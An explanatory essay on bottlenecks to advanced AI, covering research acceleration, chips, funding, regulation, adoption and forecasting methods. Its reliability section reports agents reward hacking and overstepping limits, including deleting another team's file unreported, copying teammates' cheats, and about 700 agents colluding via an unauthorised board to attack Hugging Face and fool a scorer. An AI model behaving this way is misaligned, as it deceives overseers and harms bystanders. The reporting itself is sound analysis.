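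Some researchers think that present methods lack something, such as the ability to keep learning on the job or to judge which questions are worth asking. If they are right, test scores should keep rising while the share of ordinary work that AI does to a professional standard barely moves. Something similar happened in genomics, where sequencing became far cheaper but drug development did not. One trial of six models can't show such a trend, so Epoch would have to give the same tasks to several later generations. If test scores rose for years and still no model passed, these researchers would have a strong case.

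If each generation of AI failed fewer tasks than the last, the problem would be reliability. Driverless taxis had the same problem, and more data and remote helpers eventually made them usable. AI's current situation looks more like that of driverless taxis than that of nanotechnology, so the conceptual bottleneck partly applies.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

A missing idea would matter less if AI could help to find it. The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers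 and AI use, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
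| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. The finding also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support the view that the pace has hardly changed.

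METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. It measured progress only on "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

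*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

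There are some reasons to trust the finding. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and it criticised Anthropic for understating the speed-up in an August report. However, METR depends on AI companies for access, and the finding appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress was useful to the company.

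### How much faster the researchers are working

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work that researchers do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the software uses that power. If each contributes half of the usual progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve about three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three times.
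2. Researchers improve software by running experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress goes with the square root of labour. Researchers' labour must therefore rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still. Cotra puts the present figure at about ten times.

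Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times, which is close, but people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more of the credit to chips. A company whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final model. In the model Tadepalli uses,

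software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing power^0.45

If experiments keep growing at their old pace, tripling software progress requires labour to rise more than sevenfold (3^(1/0.55) ≈ 7.4). If the company doubles its experiment computing power relative to the old trend, labour has to rise only about fourfold. After accounting for growth in experiment computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

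If Tadepalli is right, AI research will slow when chips run short, however good the AI researchers become. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power and how much of their research AI performs. Publishing these figures regularly would help settle the disagreement.

### How long tests take

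Slow, costly or dangerous tests held back five of the seven technologies. AI researchers can run most, but not all, of their tests quickly and safely. The times below are rough estimates.

| What they test | Time for one test |
|---|---|
| A proof written for a computer to check | Seconds to hours |
| A change to a program | Seconds to hours |
| A new training method on a small model | Hours to days |
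| The same method at full size | Weeks to months |
| Whether a model can run a month-long project | Weeks |
| A new chip design | Two years or more |

Drugs, by contrast, spend about ten years in trials. The 1,000 attempts in the earlier example from McNerney and colleagues would take 83 years at one a month, but only ten days for a company that ran a hundred small experiments a day.

The slow tests could still limit the overall pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled what happens when AI speeds up only coding. In a simple version, coding takes half of researchers' time, and the other half, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, cannot go any faster. Even instant coding would then only double their output. METR's results suggest that AI already helps with more than coding, or that the two kinds of work need not be done in fixed proportions.

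Full-size training runs are harder to avoid. Experiments on small models usually show how large ones will behave, but Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress depends on algorithms that work only at a new scale. Researchers could then discover them only by training larger models. Davidson thinks METR's result refutes the strong claim that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research at all, but he thinks such a shortage could still appear later.

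Tests of open-ended work are also slow. Nobody can grade a business plan or a year's research programme in seconds, and an expert who judges one may be wrong. The difficulty of grading also limits training. Developers have already used much of the good text on the public Internet, and they now have models practise on problems with answers that a program can check. Chan and Huamani report that METR saw no shortage of data at Anthropic. For open-ended work, though, developers have to pay people to write examples and judge results, much as robot makers pay people to demonstrate chores.

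Slow testing is therefore a partial bottleneck. It hardly affects code and mathematics, but it does affect the largest models and the kind of work AI does worst.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells its next generation in volume.

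Some measures have not slowed. In November Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Newer chips run large models much more efficiently than their raw speed suggests. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

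Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that use of AI models appeared to be growing faster than the supply of chips to run them.

The bottleneck in building advanced AI is most like the one solar power faced in 2008, when purified silicon was scarce until companies built more plants. Chipmakers can also expand, and they have customers waiting, which hydrogen filling stations never had. But AI computing power has been growing by about 150% a year, compared with 38% for solar capacity at its best-known pace.

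### Five more years of doubling

Five years is 60 months, so a nine-month doubling time gives

2^(60/9) ≈ 100

or a hundredfold increase. The answer is sensitive to the doubling time. Doubling every twelve months would give 32-fold growth, and every seven months, 380-fold.

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the world's 15 million needed about 17 gigawatts of electricity.

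A hundred times as much AI computing power would need 1,700 GW at today's efficiency, but chips are becoming more efficient. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electricity use grew 9.5-fold, an efficiency gain of about a third a year. Five years at that rate would make chips about four times as efficient and cut the total to about 420 GW. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022. If that continued, American data centres would need about 300 GW, or roughly 60% of current average US electricity use. Estimates of today's AI power use range from just over 10 GW to the "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the total could easily be half or twice as large.

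Funding would probably run out before electricity. Companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI data centres and chips, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, increasing it 2.5-fold annually means spending 1.8 times as much as the year before. Spending would then reach nearly $6 trillion in the third year, about as much as all US private investment today, and $19 trillion in the fifth. That could happen only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

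The nine-month doubling will therefore probably end within about three years, and a shock could end it sooner. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a war or a large earthquake there could cut off most of the supply. Predicting the end of a growth curve calls for caution, since the IEA did so wrongly for solar power for two decades, though solar never needed such a large share of the world's investment.

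A break in world chip production would not necessarily stop the leading companies immediately. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about a ninth of the total, so one company could increase its computing power severalfold by buying or renting a larger share. The physical bottleneck applies to AI, but it is more likely to slow progress a few years from now than in 2027.

### Private money and how patient it is

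Developers of advanced AI in late 2026 are not short of money in the way that Avigen and Caribou Biosciences were. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By comparison, the highest estimate of US government funding for nanotechnology since 2001 is a little over $45 billion, according to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s*.

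Companies are also spending it quickly. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending grows fourfold a year. At that pace, computing alone would use up the whole $81 billion in less than a year. Anthropic also has income from customers, which most of the earlier technologies lacked. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026.

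Epoch projected in June that, in the third quarter of 2026, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate. After that, further growth in investment would depend on borrowing, selling shares or running down savings, and therefore on investors' confidence.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* argues that nanotechnology survived its disappointments because governments spread modest sums over many projects for 25 years and didn't need a quick return. This let useful chemistry build up after the public lost interest in tiny robots. AI has no funding that can wait as long for returns on anything like its present scale. Its funding is mostly private and more than ten times larger than nanotechnology's was. The essay expects a "violent repricing event" if the public stops believing in human-like AI, but notes that the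 biggest spenders are established technology companies, which can absorb losses.

The argument is right about the danger to investors, but it is weaker evidence about the technology. Patient funding did not produce Drexler's nanofactory, because very little of it went there. Neural network research survived the 2000s on small grants, some of them Canadian, and its ideas were still available when chips became good enough.

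A collapse would first delay whatever companies had not yet paid for, such as new data centres, chip factories and the largest training runs. Existing chips would keep working, and some would become cheaper to rent as weaker companies gave them up. Researchers would keep the methods they had published. If, as Cotra assumes, computing power for training provides half of the progress, a three-year freeze in new chips would delay progress by more than a year and a half, because researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments.

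Funding is not a bottleneck for AI as of December 2026, but it could become one within months if investors lost confidence, much faster than a shortage of chips or ideas would develop. Driverless cars give some idea of what would follow. Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors gave up after spending billions, while Waymo carried on because Alphabet could afford to keep funding it. Several AI developers have parent companies of similar size, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

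## Which bottlenecks apply to using advanced AI

Even if developers build advanced AI, customers may be unable to rely on it, an accident may turn officials against it, or businesses, laboratories and hospitals may be slow to use it. Roctavian, the haemophilia gene therapy, similarly won approval but hardly sold. The AI agents of late 2026 fall short of advanced AI, but they already provide some evidence about each of these obstacles.

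### How often agents cheat

If an agent fails openly, its user can run the task again or give it to a person. An agent that cheats and reports success is harder to manage. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking. A model rewarded in training for passing a check learns ways to pass it without doing the job.

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that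 another team was still using without reporting it.

The last column of the table is calculated as (1 − cheating rate)²⁰, the chance that someone who gives an agent one task every working day for a month will see no cheating.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | Chance of 20 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 43% |
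| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Almost none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Almost none |

The calculation assumes that every task carries the same risk, which is unlikely. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, but a customer whose work never resembled that scenario would see no cheating. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the differences between models are far larger than this uncertainty, and newer models do better. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model in the same series, cheated in 14.1% of runs.

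Other tests give higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It counted a model as cheating for going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. It used another AI model to look for violations, and that model probably missed some. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

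Agents also copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, which used six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as in the first round. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

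This weakens the comparison with driverless taxis, which became usable because remote staff could rescue a car that got stuck. That problem doesn't spread from one car to another, but if Vaid's results hold outside the laboratory, cheating may already have spread through a large team of agents by the time a supervisor catches one.

Companies can also test AI agents much faster than robots. By the arithmetic used earlier for cars, a company needs about 30,000 runs without cheating to show with 95% confidence that an agent cheats in fewer than one task in 10,000. If each run takes an hour, a company running 1,000 copies at once needs 30 hours. A maker of household robots with 100 machines working eight hours a day would need more than five weeks to collect as many hours. The agent's result would hold only for tasks like those in the test, though, and the company would have to repeat the test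 for each new model.

Nobody knows how often AI fails in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users posted online. An AI model sorted them, and nobody has verified the events. About 43% involve an agent that did more than its user wanted, while only 6% involve reward hacking. The model rated 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, which means irreversible or critical harm. People seldom post about tasks that went well, so the collection can't show how common failures are.

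Reliability is a bottleneck for AI agents as of December 2026, much as it was for driverless cars in the 2010s. It matters little where someone can check the work quickly, as with most code, but a great deal in long unsupervised projects, where advanced AI would be most valuable. Error rates are falling quickly enough that this could change within a few years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking exercises in which they were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models. The attack lasted six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents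 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

METR's account is fairly strong evidence because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and went back twice after OpenAI offered them more data. But they did not examine a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

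Anthropic had this problem too. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents were partly due to human mistakes and did not involve a message board.

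On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He calls the company's conduct a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that every major AI company has found the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

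According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

The break-in resembles Jesse Gelsinger's death in some ways. Both happened during a test, before any product was on sale. Both also followed warnings, since two monkeys had died before Gelsinger did and, if California's figure is right, 80 incidents preceded the break-in. In both cases, officials acted only after the harm.

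The parallel fails on several points:

- Gelsinger died, whereas the agents broke into a company's computers. The pressure on officials to stop the research was much weaker.
- Gelsinger had volunteered, even if the consent form was misleading. Hugging Face had agreed to nothing, so the risk of AI testing falls partly on bystanders.
- Four months after Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped all of the institute's gene therapy trials with one order. Four months after the break-in, California could only ask a court to act, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same week.
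- Gene therapists could switch to a milder virus. AI companies have no such substitute, because the skills an agent needs to break into a computer are much the same as those it needs to write and repair software.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Some lawyers think the EU's research exemption covers testing of such models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, European law governs released products but not the experiments that caused the harm.

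Gene therapy was delayed mostly because researchers did not know how the immune system would react, and only a little by regulators. AI may face a similar gap in knowledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Training makes the models better at gaming their rewards, and they show less of the reasoning that researchers had relied on to catch misbehaviour. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

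The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. Marketing is an unlikely motive because these employees were criticising their own executives, although a warning that a product is too powerful can also advertise it. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

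Controlling the strongest models is therefore a conceptual bottleneck, and the most serious one for releasing advanced AI. This bottleneck would not necessarily stop companies from using the models internally, including for AI research, so progress could continue inside companies while appearing to outsiders to have stalled.

### What the law requires

Four laws now cover developers of the most capable models (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026; The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

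| Law | Starts | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | The Commission can test models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
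| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Under these four laws, an AI company can release a model without anyone's approval, whereas a drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator decides the evidence shows it is safe and effective. The American laws mainly require AI companies to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine for a first violation can't exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU has stronger powers but mostly uses them after a model is on the market.

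The US government has come closer to prior approval through informal requests. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking skills. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it (*AISN #79*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what would lead officials to delay a release.

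Laws about particular uses of AI are much stricter than laws about AI models. In the United States, software that diagnoses a disease usually needs FDA clearance as a medical device, whatever model it runs on. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways in November without needing a law about AI models.

As of December 2026, law is a weak bottleneck for releasing general-purpose AI but a strong one for AI that treats patients or drives vehicles. A fatal accident could quickly make law a stronger bottleneck for general-purpose AI, since in the earlier cases law caused delays mainly after someone was harmed.

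### How fast businesses adopt AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that people will adapt to AI and keep control of it, as they have with other powerful tools. They distinguish between inventing methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Rapid progress in methods need not speed up the later stages.

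Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This happened about forty years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because users there need evidence of reliability first.

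People often reply that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. A chatbot needs no new wiring or machines, because people already own phones and computers. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach 20%, and the personal computer took three. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of these people used AI rarely, and that it helped with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

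Surveys from 2026 support both sides. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) includes the Census Bureau's figures, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* include the others.

| Survey | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| Census Bureau | The same, among computing and publishing firms | Over 60% |
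| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees who use it at work every day | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before |

The employee figure is higher than the business figure partly because most businesses are tiny, while large ones employ most of the workforce. Reaching half of employees in under four years is fast, given that about half of American workers used a computer at work by 1997, sixteen years after IBM launched its first personal computer. But someone who asks a chatbot a question twice a year has hardly adopted it, and less than a third as many employees use AI daily.

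McKinsey's result is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. AI models improved greatly over the year, but the share of companies reporting an effect on profit did not grow. One would expect this if most companies were adding AI without reorganizing their work, as factories did when they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The measure is rough because it relies on what managers say and would miss larger gains at companies that had already reported some.

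AI may not be adopted as slowly as electricity was. An AI that worked like a capable employee could advise a company on how to reorganise, whereas a motor could not advise a factory owner on how to rearrange the machines. The AI could also do a job in its existing form, so the company might not need to reorganise much. This depends on the AI being reliable, because a company that has to check everything an agent does has to reorganise around the checking.

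AI companies are the clearest exception to slow adoption. Their models already write most of their code, and METR found that AI research at Anthropic had sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that adoption is easiest at these companies, because their staff understand the tools and can test software quickly. But advanced AI would mostly be built there, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it, except by reducing the companies' revenue. Adoption is a bottleneck on AI's effects across the economy, probably for years after the systems are good enough, but only a minor one on building them.

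### Laboratories and clinics

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 45-hour week. Nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

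The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and programmers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged even whether AI had made them faster. Google also sells AI to scientists, so it has an interest in reporting large savings. The finding about backlogs is more convincing because it is less favorable to the product and because scientists can see a list of untested ideas growing.

This problem is most severe in medicine. Even if AI designed candidate drugs instantly, patients would still have to take them for months or years before doctors knew whether they worked. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If two in ten drugs that enter trials reached the market instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new medicines, although each would take as long as before. Drugs backed by genetic evidence already succeed at 2.6 times the usual rate, so a doubling is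 plausible.

Where the task is to apply medicine that already exists, AI can enter the clinic sooner. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review explains in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Doctors' oversight loosens in stages:

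1. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each prescription afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. The state started with a task in which mistakes usually do little harm, much as Waymo started in a suburb that was easy to drive in.

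The pilot will produce only modest evidence of safety. If none of the first 500 patients came to serious harm, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious harm was below about one in 170. That may be enough for an acne cream, since doctors already know the creams' risks. For a medicine that could kill one patient in 10,000 if an AI prescribed it wrongly, ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients without a death.

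Physical and clinical testing is the bottleneck most likely to remain after advanced AI exists. Software agents can practise thousands of tasks in a day, and companies can decide to reorganise, but a drug trial for a slow disease has to last about as long as the disease takes to get worse.

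## How much the comparison should change an AI forecast

The stalled technologies of the 2000s give good reason to lower a confident forecast of advanced AI somewhat, but not to dismiss it. How far to lower it depends on the starting estimate and on whether the forecaster has already allowed for the problems seen in those cases.

### What a list of failures can show

Cases picked for having stalled can't give a rate of failure, but they can show how common a feature is among technologies that stall. A forecaster who also knows how common it is among successes can compare the two:

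likelihood ratio = share of successes with the feature ÷ share of stalls with the feature

A ratio above 1 means that finding the feature should raise the estimate. For example, AI developers can run most of their tests quickly, which was true of at most two of the seven stalled technologies, or 29%. If half of all successful technologies had quick tests, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 29, or about 1.7. If only a fifth had them, the ratio would be about 0.7, and quick tests should slightly lower the estimate. Solar power and neural networks both had quick tests, but two cases are too few to estimate the share among all successful technologies, so any figure for that share is mostly judgement.

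### A worked example in odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 75% chance is odds of 3. Updating a forecast means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence.

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 is a good test because it has a date and comes from the same decade as the other cases. Under Mullins's 30% rule, the forecast succeeds if such AI arrives between 2022 and early 2036. In Mullins's study, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, giving odds of 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or 0.59. This example treats human-level AI as advanced AI because the two set a similar bar.

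| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of 37% | | 0.59 |
| Five of the 14 years have passed without advanced AI | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| The forecast extends a measured trend | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Customers already pay for early versions | 2 | 1.20 |
| Most tests are quick | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| Agents are unreliable in long, unsupervised work | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Nobody knows how to control the strongest models | 0.7 | 0.76 |

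Odds of 0.76 are a 43% chance of advanced AI by early 2036.

Two of the ratios come from data. If a successful forecast is equally likely to come true in any of the 14 years, the chance that it would still be open now is nine in 14, or 0.64. Forecasts that extended a trend succeeded 48% of the time in Mullins's study, and the odds for 48% are 1.6 times the odds for 37%. The other four ratios are guesses. The ratio for customers reflects the early buyers who paid for solar panels and laptop batteries but not for fuel cells. The last two reflect the reliability problems of driverless taxis and the unexplained immune reaction that delayed gene therapy.

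Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Customers pay for AI partly because the trend has already made it useful, so the table may count the same fact twice. If the customer ratio is 1 instead of 2, the answer falls to 27%.

Other reasonable people would choose different ratios. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives no credit for customers or quick tests and sets the last two ratios at 0.4 and 0.5, while a confident one sets the last four at 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.9. The next table combines their choices with four starting rates from earlier studies.

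| Starting rate | Cautious ratios | Ratios in the example | Confident ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk's magazine lists, 10% | 2% | 13% | 33% |
| Mullins's dated forecasts, 37% | 11% | 43% | 72% |
| RAND's 16 applications, 50% | 17% | 56% | 82% |
| Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, 76% | 39% | 80% | 93% |

The top and bottom rows fit advanced AI badly because Funk's test was a $10 billion market, which AI has already passed, and Kott and Perconti counted a single working system anywhere as a success. The middle rows are better starting points, but their answers still range from 11% to 82%, so any precise figure from this method depends mostly on the ratios the forecaster chose.

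The method is more useful for measuring how much the stalled cases matter. These cases supply the two warnings at the bottom of the first table, which together multiply the odds by 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. That factor cuts a 90% chance to 79%, a 50% chance to 30% and a 10% chance to 4%. Forecasters who have already allowed for unreliable agents and uncontrolled models would be double-counting if they applied it again.

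### Multiplying ten steps

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these chances to get 0.4%.

| Step | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
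|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for such an AI | 60% | Much closer, though AI still fails at a lot of ordinary work |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% | Overtaken in mathematics and code, open for physical skills |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | Probably overtaken for much computer work |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
| Huge growth in chips and electricity | 46% | Under way |
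| No derailment by regulation (70%), by AI itself (90%), by war (70%), by a pandemic (90%) or by a depression (95%) | 38% together | None so far |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on driverless cars for the learning step of their forecast. A program can learn Go by playing itself millions of times, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and see who won. A car company has to send fleets onto real roads and pay people to judge the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected many jobs to resemble driving. Their expectation still looks right for household robots, but it was wrong for programming and mathematics, where AI can practise on problems that a computer can check.

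The estimate rises from 0.4% to 16% if the first step is raised to 85%, learning, running costs and chips are raised to 80% each, and robots are left out because intellectual work does not need them. The last five chances, which include war and depression, are unchanged and become the main limit. They are probably too pessimistic, because a war in 2038 could not derail an AI that arrived in 2031.

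Critics also object to the method itself. The AI safety research website Alignment Forum describes the problem in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which draws on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

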